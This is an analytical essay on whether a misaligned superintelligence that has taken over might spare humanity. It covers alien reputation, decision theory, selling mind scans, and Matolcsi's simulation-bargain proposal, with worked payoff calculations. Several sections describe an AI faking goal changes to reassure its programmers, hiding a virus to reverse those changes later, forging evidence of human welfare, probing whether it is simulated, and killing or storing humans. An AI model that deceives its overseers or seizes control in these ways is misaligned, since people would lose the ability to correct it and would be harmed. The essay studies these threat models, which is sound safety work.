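The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) is best known for warning, much as Bostrom does, that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety" unless its designers took special precautions. He is more hopeful about how agents deal with one another. In *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence* (2009), he says that two agents may cooperate because their goals support each other, they can avoid harming each other, or one feels compassion for the other. His slides for Self-Aware Systems' *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009) describe the history of life as a series of steps towards cooperation, such as those from single cells to bodies and from solitary animals to colonies. But every step needed some way of dealing with cheats, such as the immune systems that fight cancer in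 bodies and the police and courts in societies.

Mark Waser, an AI researcher, thinks reason alone leads to universal benevolence. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* tells an agent not to be selfish, not to be short-sighted, and to advance everyone's goals as much as its own. Waser says he would follow these rules out of self-interest, "to obtain assistance, prevent interference, and most effectively achieve my goals". A sensible community punishes members who behave badly, if only by refusing to help them. J. Storrs Hall made a similar appeal in the letter to future AIs that opens his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. According to Turchin, Hall urged them to keep whatever conscience humans had given them because it would help them cooperate with other AIs.

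A small game shows what this reasoning depends on. Two countries share a border, and each year each country chooses to trade or raid. The table gives what a country gains in one year.

| | The other country trades | The other country raids |
|---|---|---|
| **It trades** | 3 | 0 |
| **It raids** | 5 | 1 |

If the countries expected to meet only once, each would do better by raiding, whatever the other did. Suppose instead that there is always a probability δ of another year, and that each country trades until the other raids it, then raids forever. A country that always trades expects a total of 3 / (1 − δ). A country that raids expects 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Trading is better if δ is more than one half, so two selfish countries can stay at peace if they will probably meet again.

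They stay at peace only because each can retaliate. Let w be what the raider gains in each year after its first raid. Trading is better only if

3 > 5(1 − δ) + δw

If the victim can hold the raider down to 1 a year, δ must be more than one half, as before. If the victim can only hold the raider down to 2.9, δ must be more than 95%. If the raider still gains 3 or more, no value of δ is high enough to deter it. For example, a country that had disarmed its neighbour could go on collecting 5 a year.

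Waser's argument assumes that an agent needs others. He describes himself as "obligatorily gregarious", but a superintelligence might not be. *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, similarly says that an AI has an instrumental reason to be benevolent only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is. Joshua Fox made the same point in a talk summarised by Cannon (2010) in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*. This kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent, which humans may be unable to do to a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) also think an AI is unlikely to keep a benevolent disposition it acquired earlier, or to come to value human welfare for its own sake, unless developers deliberately design for it.

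Suppose an AI that could still lose a fight gets 3 by cooperating, 5 by fighting and winning, and nothing by fighting and losing. It should cooperate unless its chance of winning is above 60%. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggests building AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and from successful aggression. If cooperation gave the AI 4.9 instead of 3, it should cooperate unless its chance of winning was above 98%, though a superintelligence might well be more confident than that.

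### An audience among the stars

Economists have long asked when a ruler will treat much weaker subjects well, and one answer is that it helps if the subjects can move to a rival's territory. Humans under a superintelligence would have nowhere to go. But a country that could raid a weak neighbour has a reason to hold back if a third country, strong enough to hurt it, trades only with countries that leave their weak neighbours alone. This is true even if the weak neighbour can't retaliate.

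An AI that had conquered the Earth might meet such a third party later. The fullest version of this argument concludes that an AI should spare whoever created it, a policy called "preserve progenitors". It starts from a model by the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues, who suggest that some civilisations expand very fast and that we don't see them because their light has not reached us yet. If humans appeared early in the history of the universe, many other civilisations are still to come, and an AI from Earth might meet some of them within hundreds of millions of years. The model is controversial, partly because it depends on treating humans as typical observers. But the argument applies even if the AI doesn't believe the model, as long as it can't rule out such a meeting.

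The AI would not know how other civilisations reasoned, whether they were stronger than it, or whether they had been loyal to their own creators. They would not know its character either, and might judge it by its past. If it had destroyed its creators, they might conclude that it was ruthless or bad at long-term planning, and treat it as a threat. Sparing humans would insure against this. Turchin argues that the mere possibility of being watched gives the AI enough reason to do so. He proposes that it spend a millionth of its resources on benevolence, which he argues would raise its chance of survival by more than a millionth.

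Suppose the AI thinks it has a 10% chance of meeting a civilisation strong enough to matter, and that good relations with it would be worth 1% of everything the AI could achieve. If sparing humans uses up a billionth of that total, the AI should spare them if doing so would raise the chance of good relations in such a meeting by at least one in a million.

But sparing humans may take so few resources that it would not impress anyone. Observers learn something from a signal only if the wrong kind of agent wouldn't send it. In the example, the prospect of good relations is worth 0.1% of everything the AI could achieve, so even a ruthless AI would give up a billionth of everything it could achieve to improve its chances. Aliens who found humans alive would therefore learn little about its character. Defenders of "preserve progenitors" reply that an AI could treat humans far more generously,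 since a rich man impresses nobody by giving away a tiny part of his fortune. But to deter every ruthless imitator, the AI would have to give up more than the reputation was worth, and it would do that only if it cared about humans anyway.

If nearly all AIs spared their creators because doing so was easy, an AI that destroyed its creators would look unusually impatient, careless or hostile, and others might reasonably avoid it. Humans could then survive because of a convention, even if no one felt kindly towards them. But each AI would follow the convention only if it expected others to enforce it, and an AI that had never met any others would have to guess whether they would.

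An AI's response to this argument would also depend on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that causes the best expected results, so the AI would spare humans only while it expected aliens to find out and reward it. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Sparing humans might be good news because it would suggest that AIs generally show restraint and that the next one it meets will spare it. But destroying them might also be good news if the AI thought that ruthless AIs were the ones that survived. Under logical decision theories, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. Such an AI might think that its decision to spare its creators also settled what many similar AIs would do.

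Defenders of the policy think logical decision theories give the AI the strongest reason to spare humans, and causal decision theory the weakest. I am not convinced, because reputation works by ordinary cause and effect. An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing when a distant AI spares its own creators. It wants the distant AI to spare it, and an AI could easily treat powerful strangers well and helpless creators badly. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even two AIs with the same decision theory may describe a problem differently or attend to different evidence. One AI's choice may then be weak evidence of the other's.

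### Joining a society, and asking it for help

Bostrom calls those who might judge an AI the "cosmic host", meaning the powerful agents whose preferences or agreements would set the norms that prevail on the largest scale. He includes alien civilisations, their AIs and whoever might be running our world as a simulation. He thinks humans may have both moral and selfish reasons to build an AI that such a society would accept as a good citizen. According to Turchin's summary, Bostrom had earlier proposed giving an AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere.

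An AI that wanted to be accepted would have to guess the host's norms. Those norms might require members to protect their creators, or they might concern only how members treat one another. Bostrom warns against assuming that human norms should prevail. An AI could therefore be a good cosmic citizen and still have no reason to preserve humanity.

James Miller, one of the writers who appealed directly to a future AI, has proposed that humans use powerful radio transmitters to warn other civilisations that the Earth might soon produce a dangerous superintelligence. The message would tell them never to run any program they receive from Earth, because an AI might spread by sending itself as a signal. It would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promise that humans would do the same for any AI the aliens made.

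Miller suggests aiming the message at the Andromeda galaxy as well as at nearby stars. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so an AI would have to wait about five million years to learn whether anyone there had replied. If it put off all expansion for that long, it would lose about 0.1% of the galaxies within reach, at Ord's rate. But it would only have to leave humans alone while it waited, and could still expand elsewhere.

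Critics doubted that any signal we can send would be detectable so far away, and thought that aliens close enough to intervene would already know about us. One defender compared the plan to shouting from a window that there is a killer in the room, when neither the victim nor the killer knows whether anyone can hear.

The analogy is good, but it overstates how much the shout would change. A superintelligence would have considered the possibility of aliens even if we had sent them no message, and it could estimate better than we can how far the signal would carry. Our promise to repay the aliens is also worth little, because we may soon lose the power to keep it. Like the letters to a future AI, the message might do more good as training text.

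### Selling stored minds

Soares grants that an AI might keep brain scans to sell, and aliens might want to buy them. They could pay in whatever the AI valued, for example by turning some of their own matter into paperclips. Friendly aliens might then run the scans and give the people a small region of space to live in. Soares thinks humans might do the same if they had built a friendly AI and met another AI that had wiped out its creators.

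The chance to sell scans of human minds to aliens is one of the more plausible reasons for an indifferent AI to save anything of us. The scans would take up so little material that even a remote chance of a sale would justify keeping them, and the AI could sell copies to many buyers. But the prospect of a sale gives it no reason to leave anyone alive on Earth once it has good scans, and people would then depend on the buyers' kindness. Soares asks what would happen if the aliens were not nice. A buyer might want human minds for experiments, or just to resell them.

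If kind buyers paid well for scans of an AI's creators, every AI that expected to meet them would know it could kill its creators and still profit. Refusing to pay would give AIs a better reason to keep their creators alive, but would abandon the minds already stored. An AI might even threaten to make the stored people suffer unless someone paid for them. Civilisations that wanted to discourage such threats might have to turn away victims they could have rescued.

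### Changing what one wants in order to be trusted

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI that needed other powerful agents might go beyond behaving well for show and rewrite its own final goals. They imagine an AI that promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Alice foresees that the AI would gain nothing by paying her afterwards, so she doesn't help. If the AI could visibly change itself so that it hated to break its word, Alice would believe the promise, and the AI would be better off by the standards of its old goals.

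An AI would normally have a reason to change its goals to suit others only if it cared how they treated it and they could see at least part of what it wanted. Miller and his co-authors describe a paperclip-making AI whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. To reassure them, it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it worries about how other people will treat it, so it gives a third of the weight to humanity's flourishing. By the time it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

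The change saves humanity in the story because the AI makes it while it is still weak and expects people to catch it if it only pretends to change. An AI that could deceive people would do better to pretend. It could also make a real change but secretly arrange to reverse it, for instance by hiding a virus near its own code. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for such tricks, and they expect the AI to search for any that its past self may have left behind.

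On their account, an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would have no reason to change its goals. It might eventually meet equals and make concessions to them. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks could form an alliance in which each gives half of its concern to the other's product. Humans could benefit from such a bargain only if one of the parties already cared about them. In the published version of the story, the paperclip-maker already cares about humanity, and its allies each adopt a little of that concern.

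The paper also gives a reason why other civilisations might distrust an AI's record. They might learn something from how it had treated life on Earth, but an AI that can change its goals could be kind for a million years and then change. Miller and colleagues note that such an AI would also have less reason to protect its reputation, because it could win back trust by rewriting itself.

Fiercer competition might leave no room for humans at all. The earlier draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrates this with a classroom example. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort for help. He destroys its remaining food, then offers to end hunger for the 70% of citizens who mutilate themselves most. Unless the citizens make a pact, nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death.

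Miller and colleagues consider a case in which many AIs have the same technology and any that falls slightly behind dies. They think each AI might give up almost everything it originally wanted in order to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy. It could not devote even a billionth of its resources to humans unless sparing them made it more competitive. The AIs could escape this pressure by agreeing to compete less, but each would fear that the others were cheating.

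### Faked happiness and other objections

Aliens might not be able to tell whether humans were really doing well. The AI could kill everyone and forge the evidence, or alter people's brains so that they smiled for visitors. If forgery used fewer resources than looking after people, every AI would prefer it, and observers would stop asking for evidence.

An AI that had treated its creators well would want others to check, though, and could invite inspectors or keep records that were hard to forge. Miller and colleagues give another example, in which an attacker does not know whether a castle is strong or weak. A defender known to be incapable of lying will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so silence shows that it is weak. Similarly, if every AI with healthy creators welcomed visitors, an AI that turned them away would look guilty.

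Visitors from other civilisations can judge an AI by its treatment of weaker minds only if they can find evidence that it cannot fake, and an older, stronger civilisation would have the best chance of finding it. The AI also could not alter light that had already left Earth showing the sudden end of human cities, although that light might be much too faint to read. To pass a very close inspection, the AI might need to simulate people's lives in such detail that it was running them as uploads. A rougher fake might satisfy visitors who only wanted to see a few happy humans.

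The visitors might prefer to examine the AI itself. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easy to understand, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. They would then not need to infer an AI's character from the state of its creators. Defenders of "preserve progenitors" answer that no AI would want to open its mind to a stranger that might be cleverer, because the stranger could find weaknesses to exploit or display a false mind in place of its own. Miller and colleagues describe a partial solution in which AIs submit their code to a program that reveals only their goals.

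Soares suggests that an AI could include a part that humans did not understand but that any superintelligence could read at once. This part would make the AI keep its bargains only with agents clever enough to notice it. Aliens who examined the AI would see that it would deal honestly with them, even if it had cheated humanity. Some might refuse to deal with it on principle, but Soares doubts that many would, or that they could offer as much as the AI had gained by cheating. I think this is the most serious objection to the argument from reputation, because powerful strangers mainly need to know how an AI will treat *them*.

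Humans might also be too unimportant to affect relations between superintelligences. Australia opposes Japanese whaling but still trades with Japan. Observers who cared about us might likewise object, then drop the matter when something more important came up. The AI would presumably have to worry only about observers who cared a great deal, or who could reward it for sparing humans without giving up much.

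Other observers might admire ruthlessness, or think an AI weak for keeping its creators. Turchin argues that these possibilities don't simply cancel out, because only killing humans is irreversible, so an AI unsure of who is observing it should wait. This reply is sensible if the observers judge the AI by what they find on arrival. If ruthless observers looked at how quickly it had acted, waiting would count against it. The AI might also fear that humans would side with the newcomers at first contact.

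If all these objections failed, how people lived would depend on the observers' standards. An AI might keep a few thousand humans at bare subsistence because that was enough to avoid a penalty. It might treat them much better if the observers cared about freedom and happiness and could tell whether humans had them. But the AI would have no reason of its own to do more than the observers required, and might kill everyone once it had established that no observers were coming.

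### Cooperation without contact

Turchin's two Bobs help each other without communicating, and some writers think an AI could likewise have reason to help distant minds that it will never meet. Suppose you play the trading and raiding game once against an exact copy of yourself in a separate room, a situation known as the twin prisoner's dilemma. You cannot affect what your copy does, so under causal decision theory you should raid. But your copy thinks exactly as you do, so it will make the same choice. You will each get 1 if you raid and 3 if you trade. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded that you should trade, and he called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

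The other player need not be a perfect copy. If it will make the same choice as you with probability p, whichever choice you make, you can expect 3p from trading and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, from raiding. On evidential decision theory, you should trade if 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, which is when p is above about 71%. Trading can also be right under logical decision theories, provided that your reasoning determines what the other player does and your choices don't just happen to match.

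In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld applies this idea to the universe as a whole. Modern physics suggests that the universe may be enormous, or one of many, in which case there are probably agents elsewhere who reason much as we do but want different things. If we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they take ours into account. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another, far beyond its reach, wants thumbtacks. Some places near each AI might be unusually well suited to making the other's product. If each AI made some of the other's product there, both could end up with more of what they wanted without ever communicating.

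Some people infer that a paperclip-making AI with a logical decision theory would leave humanity a few stars. In a 2022 reply, Soares argues that they have misunderstood why such agents cooperate. He begins with a variation on Newcomb's problem. In the original puzzle, one box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in a second box only if it expected you to take that box alone. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking only the second box is worth p × $1 million on average, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1 million + $1,000. So you should take only the second box if p is more than 50.05%. An agent with a logical decision theory does so, because the contents of the second box depend on how it chooses.

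In Soares's version, a being called Omicron fills both boxes whatever it expects the agent to do. The agent takes both because it wants money and this gets it more. This surprises an onlooker who thought such agents always took one box. In the same way, the agent would cooperate with a twin but not with a rock that had the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing however it is treated. The agent would cooperate with the rock if it thought most of the powerful agents it will meet punish those who take advantage of rocks, but Soares doubts that they do.

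To an AI, humans may look much like the rock. They had one thing the AI wanted, the power to decide whether to create it. If they had released it only because they could foresee that it would repay them, it would have had a reason to be an AI that repaid them. But suppose they released it because rivals were close behind, or because they thought it had a 50% chance of sharing the universe equally and considered a quarter of the universe on average a good deal. They would then have released a cheat just as readily as an honest AI, and the cheat would have ended up with twice as much.

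To bargain with an AI, humans would need a way to tell an honest AI from one that would cheat them. They would also have to specify what they wanted in terms the AI could not misread. Soares thinks that anyone who could do both could probably build an AI that was good to humans without a bargain.

Soares thinks a tiny chance of having made such a bargain might not persuade a superintelligence to give its creators even one star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. In his view, it could become confident enough to refuse by gathering evidence that they had not really predicted its behaviour. It would need about as much evidence as the results of 80 coin tosses provide, and could look for it in people's brains and the records of how they had decided. His estimate may be too confident, since the AI would also have to be nearly certain that it was reasoning correctly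 about an unsolved problem in decision theory, but humans could hardly rely on it making a mistake in their favour.

Friendly civilisations elsewhere might trade for our survival. By Oesterheld's reasoning, they could make some paperclips in their own part of the universe, expecting that AIs like ours would spare their creators. Soares objects that they could usually do more good by using the same resources at home. This is persuasive if they only want there to be as many happy beings as possible, because they could create new ones without trading with anyone. They would have a reason to trade if they cared about the particular people in danger, like the widow who won't accept a happier stranger in place of her husband. Distant aliens might feel that way about threatened species in general, but any humans who had survived elsewhere would have more reason to feel that way about us.

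## Bargaining with an AI through simulations

Humans who survived elsewhere might be able to protect us without ever reaching us. They could simulate worlds like ours, wait for an AI to take over in each one, and reward the AIs that spared people. If the AI on the real Earth could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, it might spare us in the hope of a reward.

### From the simulation argument to anthropic capture

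The plan builds on the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003. A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate its own past in detail, including people whose experiences were just like real people's. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred lasted long enough to do this and ran a thousand simulations. There would then be ten simulated histories for every real one, and people who couldn't tell which kind they lived in should think theirs was probably simulated. Bostrom concluded that we are almost certainly in a simulation unless nearly all civilisations die out before they can run many simulations, or nearly all that could run them choose not to.

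An AI that had just taken over the Earth could reason in the same way and doubt that it was in base reality, the physical world that is not itself a simulation. It might have more cause for doubt than we do, because later civilisations would have special reasons to simulate the moment when a superintelligence first appears.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi traces the idea of protecting people by using an AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation to Rolf Nelson, who posted it on SL4, an online message board, in 2007. Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Anthropic reasoning means working out where you are likely to be from the fact that you exist and what you observe. An AI could be "captured" if this reasoning made it worry about simulators, whether or not any exist.

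Soares argued against several versions of the idea in 2022. He said that humans with present technology could not build a convincing fake world, because the real one contains far more computing power. An AI could check whether its world was able to factor very large numbers, or make brilliant trades and see whether the stock market reacted as it would with real traders. He also argued that humans could not get half the universe from an AI by promising to simulate it later and give it 1% of the universe in return, because an AI that refused would keep everything and nobody would ever run the simulations.

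Matolcsi accepts both points. In his version, the simulators are a different civilisation that never lost control of its AI, so they have their own resources to offer. They also ask for one planet, not half the universe.

### The proposal

Suppose that humanity, or a civilisation much like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its values and then settles a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that this civilisation use a small share of its resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations need only fool an AI that is barely capable of taking over the world. If computers could not run simulations that convincing, the civilisation could set aside physical planets under a false sky and let life evolve there, monitored by tiny robots.

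When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leave humans unharmed. It must then rewrite its code so that it lets humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real, and it must not try to find out.

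If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

An AI in base reality would never meet the simulators. After rewriting its code to spare the humans, it could conquer the rest of the universe. As its territory grew, it would become more confident that nobody was simulating anything so large, but its new code would still prevent it from going back and killing the humans.

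Matolcsi also suggests varying the AI's reward according to how it treats humanity. He would give it the full ten planets for leaving humanity alone, and fewer in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would give two planets if it permanently left some population alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran them as uploads with experiences like those of the originals. He would add up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants did not really object to, such as ending animal suffering without disturbing people too much.

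Soares thinks it would be very hard to tell an AI precisely what we want. Matolcsi replies that the AI would only have to predict what would please the simulators, much as it learned during training to predict what would please its developers. It might get some details wrong, but leaving people alone is a far simpler request than building them a perfect world.

### When the AI should accept

Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in a simulation whose makers would reward it. Let G be the reward and C what it would give up in base reality by sparing humans. If it spares them, it gains G with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It should therefore spare them if

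pG > (1 − p)C

If the AI is offered ten planets for sparing one, this becomes 10p > 1 − p, so it should comply if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. With an offer of a hundred planets, 1% would be just enough. The calculation counts the spared planet as a loss only in base reality, because sparing a simulated Earth does not reduce the number of real paperclips the AI can make.

The AI could estimate p from how often civilisations succeed. Suppose a fraction q of them keep control of their AIs, and each of these runs n simulations of a takeover. For every 1 − q real takeovers there are qn simulated ones, so

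p = qn / (qn + 1 − q)

If half of all civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations, p is two thirds, an example Matolcsi gives in the comments. Putting this formula into the condition above gives

nG > C(1 − q) / q

An AI that maximises its expected results would care only about the total reward that a successful civilisation gives across all its simulations. One simulation with a reward of a hundred planets would be as persuasive as ten simulations with ten planets each. Soares similarly argues that running more simulations does nothing to persuade an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips. Matolcsi agrees, but he would still rather run many simulations, because a young AI might be less consistent. Like many people, it might ignore a small chance of a huge reward but take a likely one seriously.

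If the AI followed a logical decision theory, the survivors might not need simulations. They could predict whether it would spare its humans and, if so, make paperclips for it, an arrangement called acausal trade. Both sides could gain because they value planets differently. A paperclip-maker would rather have ten planets than one, while many people with a whole universe available to them would gladly give up ten distant planets to save a world full of humans.

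### When sparing humans means waiting

Promising the AI ten planets would be far too little if it had to delay its expansion to spare the Earth. Matolcsi thinks the survivors should find out how much an AI expects to lose and promise it much more. He believes they could easily raise about one ten-millionth of their resources for this. If the survivors control as much as the AI would, the same formula gives the share of civilisations that would have to succeed for that amount to be enough.

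| Delay from sparing humans | Loss to the AI, as a share of everything within reach | Share of civilisations that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One year, at Matolcsi's upper figure | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 11 |
| One year, at Ord's rate | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 |
| One month, at Ord's rate | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 6,000 |

If the survivors divided the reachable universe equally among eight billion people, and at least half of civilisations succeeded, just 80 people could cover a year's delay at the higher figure by donating their shares.

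### An AI that only wants to survive

An AI that wanted only to stay alive, or to finish a large but limited task, would have little use for an extra planet. Matolcsi thinks humans could therefore ask it for much more, including control of the universe. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it built a successor that shared human values and would protect the AI, then handed over power. If it kept power but spared humans, they would give it a 50% chance of survival. If it harmed people unnecessarily, its chance would be at most 25%.

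Suppose that in base reality the AI would be certain to survive if it kept power, and 99% likely to survive if it handed power over. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation, its overall chance of survival is p + 0.99(1 − p) if it hands over power, and 0.5p + (1 − p) if it keeps power but spares humans. Handing over is better if p is more than about 2%. The threshold for simply sparing people is much lower. If leaving them alive added one in a million to the AI's risk of destruction, it should spare them if p is more than about four in a million.

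But an AI that gave up the universe so readily would attract other simulators, and it could not give the same universe to all of them. It might also conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live. Matolcsi mentions this possibility in his essay, and in the comments he accepted that demanding the universe was less likely to work than he had thought. He still expects an AI of this kind to spare the Earth, since it would give up so little by doing so.

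### Whether enough civilisations survive

Soares doubts that there would be enough survivors to keep their side of the bargain. On the many-worlds interpretation, the world is always splitting into branches, and humanity's fate may be nearly the same in all of them. A 20% estimate of humanity's chance of survival may then reflect our ignorance of that fate rather than survival in 20% of the branches. Similarly, someone can think the odds that something could travel faster than light are better than one in a billion without thinking that one photon in every billion does.

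Suppose our survival would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The surviving branches would then have 1/2⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, where a branch's weight acts as its probability. The survivors would have to give an AI nearly 4 × 10²² times what it gave up. Ord estimates that only 10²¹ to 10²³ stars are within reach, so Soares says the survivors would struggle to secure a single star for humans in the branches where we lost.

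They could still trade for a planet, because the Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. But they could not compensate an AI for even one second of delay, because at Ord's rate that would take more than 200,000 times everything they owned.

Matolcsi replies that the survivors need not have split off from us recently. An AI only has to believe that civilisations roughly like ours sometimes succeed, and some of those might have diverged from us two hundred years ago. If success was rare, the survivors could run more simulations or offer the AI more. They could also simulate people who were less organised than we are, so an AI that found its makers hopelessly incompetent could not conclude that no similar civilisation had done better.

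In the comments, he and another participant applied the argument to Soares's own career. They argued that Soares's birth depended on tiny chance events, so if his work has lowered the risk of a takeover by even one in ten billion, a little luck several decades ago must have been able to change the outcome in at least about that share of branches. If his work hasn't lowered the risk by even that much, he might save more lives by buying mosquito nets. Soares answered that he had been thinking of people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching. He guessed that more than 75 lucky events would be necessary starting from 2024, though he wasn't sure, and thought 75 would very likely be enough starting from fifty years earlier.

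This makes the lowest estimate of the survivors' weight hard to defend, but a weight of one in ten billion would still be very low. At Ord's rate, survivors that rare would have to give up about a sixth of everything they had to compensate an AI for a month's delay, and compensating it for a year's delay would take more than they had. The plan therefore works only if success is much more common than that or the AI loses very little time.

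Greenblatt compares the arrangement to insurance. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. If those that keep control would use some of their resources to rescue the others, everyone survives unless all three fail, so each planet's risk of not surviving falls from one half to one eighth. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker who asks to join a health insurance pool when he already has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. Others might help him out of charity, but they would gain nothing by insuring him.

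Greenblatt answers that we don't yet know whether we are the smoker, and that people would have wanted to join the pool before they knew. His answer works only if civilisations in our position have different fates. If the alignment problem is too hard for all of them, none will be left to fulfil the bargain.

### Finding the right AI to pay

The survivors would also struggle to know what the AIs in other branches wanted. Soares points out that one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. The survivors can easily solve this by studying the AI they simulate and giving it whatever it values. But for the bargain to work, the AI in base reality must believe that AIs with its own goals are among those the survivors reward.

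One commenter supposed that there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, too many for any civilisation to simulate and reward. Matolcsi replied that the survivors in each branch could pick one at random, so every kind of AI would receive its share across all branches. As with Turchin's two Bobs, each civilisation would usually help a stranger, but everyone could still get help from another civilisation.

Soares then argued that the survivors would not know which worlds to pick from. Someone who sees a gas filling a box can easily invent a plausible arrangement of its molecules, but will almost never find one that could have come from the gas's actual starting point. Likewise, the survivors might simulate worlds that looked realistic but physics would never produce. Matolcsi answered that a young AI could not tell the difference either. They agreed to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would say, but Soares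 conceded the point while they were still working out the terms. He accepted that the survivors could wait until aliens in their own region were about to lose control to an AI, and use that AI as their sample.

Soares still thinks this makes the simulations unnecessary. Survivors who found such an AI could openly offer to buy the people who had made it, so he regards the plan as a complicated way of selling stored minds to aliens. But most of the reward Matolcsi proposes is for leaving people alive and free, not for storing scans of them. Matolcsi also thinks simulations would provide some protection if the AI explored its surroundings and found no aliens to sell to.

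### Whether the survivors would want to pay

Survivors who could make the trade might still prefer to keep their planets. Soares guesses that one large universe would allow more than twice as much enjoyment as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun together than in separate rooms. Matolcsi accepts that people who only want to maximize happiness should refuse, but he expects others to give up part of their own shares. He finds it inconsistent to warn parents that AI will probably kill their children and then be unwilling to give up a billionth of the future's resources to prevent it.

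Matolcsi promises to keep his side of the bargain if he lives to see such a future. He published the essay partly so that an AI would read it and take it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such promises. Some commenters doubted that he could bind his future self. One compared him to a child who promises to spend all his money on comic books and toys if he ever becomes rich. Matolcsi thought such a child might well keep his word if he had promised only one hundred-millionth of his fortune.

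Another commenter warned him against committing before anyone understands acausal trade, because blackmailers might exploit firm promises. He then weakened his promise, saying that he would remember how frightening it was not to know whether humanity would survive, and would support the plan unless someone found a serious new objection.

Whether the promise binds him matters less than whether an AI would expect people like him to keep it. An AI that gave them only an even chance of keeping it might still accept, since an offer of ten planets for one could be worth taking at even lower odds.

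### Rival simulators

An AI might suspect that it was in a simulation but have no idea what the simulators wanted. Soares asks why they would reward kindness to humans rather than the AI's skill at pursuing its own goals, or filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi concedes that the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignored them all, or obeyed some who were hostile to us. He considers this unlikely because a successful human civilisation is an obvious candidate for the simulator.

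Suppose the AI gives probability r to simulators who would pay the same reward G for destroying humanity. It should then spare humans only if

(p − r)G > (1 − p − r)C

If friendly simulators offer the AI ten planets for sparing humans, and the AI puts the chance that it is in their simulation (p) at 20%, its decision depends on the chance that it is in a hostile simulation that rewards the opposite (r). If r is 5%, the AI should comply, because its expected gain of 1.5 planets exceeds its expected loss of 0.75. If r is 15%, it should not, because the gain falls to 0.5 and the loss is 0.65. Humans are therefore safe only if friendly simulators seem clearly more likely, or more generous, than hostile ones.

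The hostile simulators might be AIs that had already killed everyone. One commenter pointed out that such an AI could run simulations in which it rewarded young AIs for ignoring human wishes. These simulations could be short and crude. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take far more resources than the simulations. An AI that wanted only paperclips would not give up several planets just so that another AI could have one more, while some people would give up a great deal to save the Earth. This is a good reason to expect humans to offer larger rewards than the AI, unless the AI also wanted something to do with the Earth in particular.

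Another commenter suggested that if crows or whales had evolved into the dominant species in some branches, they too might reward anyone who treated crows or whales well in other branches. The commenter thought humans should take this into account now. Matolcsi agreed that this was a slight extra reason to be kind to animals, but he doubted that an advanced species descended from crows would care much about its less intelligent relatives. Some of the human survivors, by contrast, would remember fearing that an AI would kill their families.

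### AIs that would refuse

A misaligned AI might not take simulations seriously. It could refuse to give up a planet in front of it for the sake of beings it has never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI this unimaginative would fail to take over the world, but he notes that some people who are very shrewd about politics would never act on such an argument. A successful takeover would therefore be only weak evidence that the AI would act on it.

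The opposite worry is that an AI that listened would believe anyone who claimed to be simulating it, and would lose everything to tricksters before it could take over. A defender of the plan replied that this offer would leave the AI with more resources on average, so the AI could accept it without being gullible. This reply depends on the AI being able to tell a credible offer from an invented one.

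The AI would also have to decide whether to spare humans during the takeover or just after it, when sparing them would require the greatest sacrifice and the AI would be least able to predict what a distant civilisation would do. To make a promise that its far more intelligent successors would keep, it would have to solve an alignment problem of its own. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed, and thinks it would have to solve this problem anyway before it could safely build anything more intelligent than itself.

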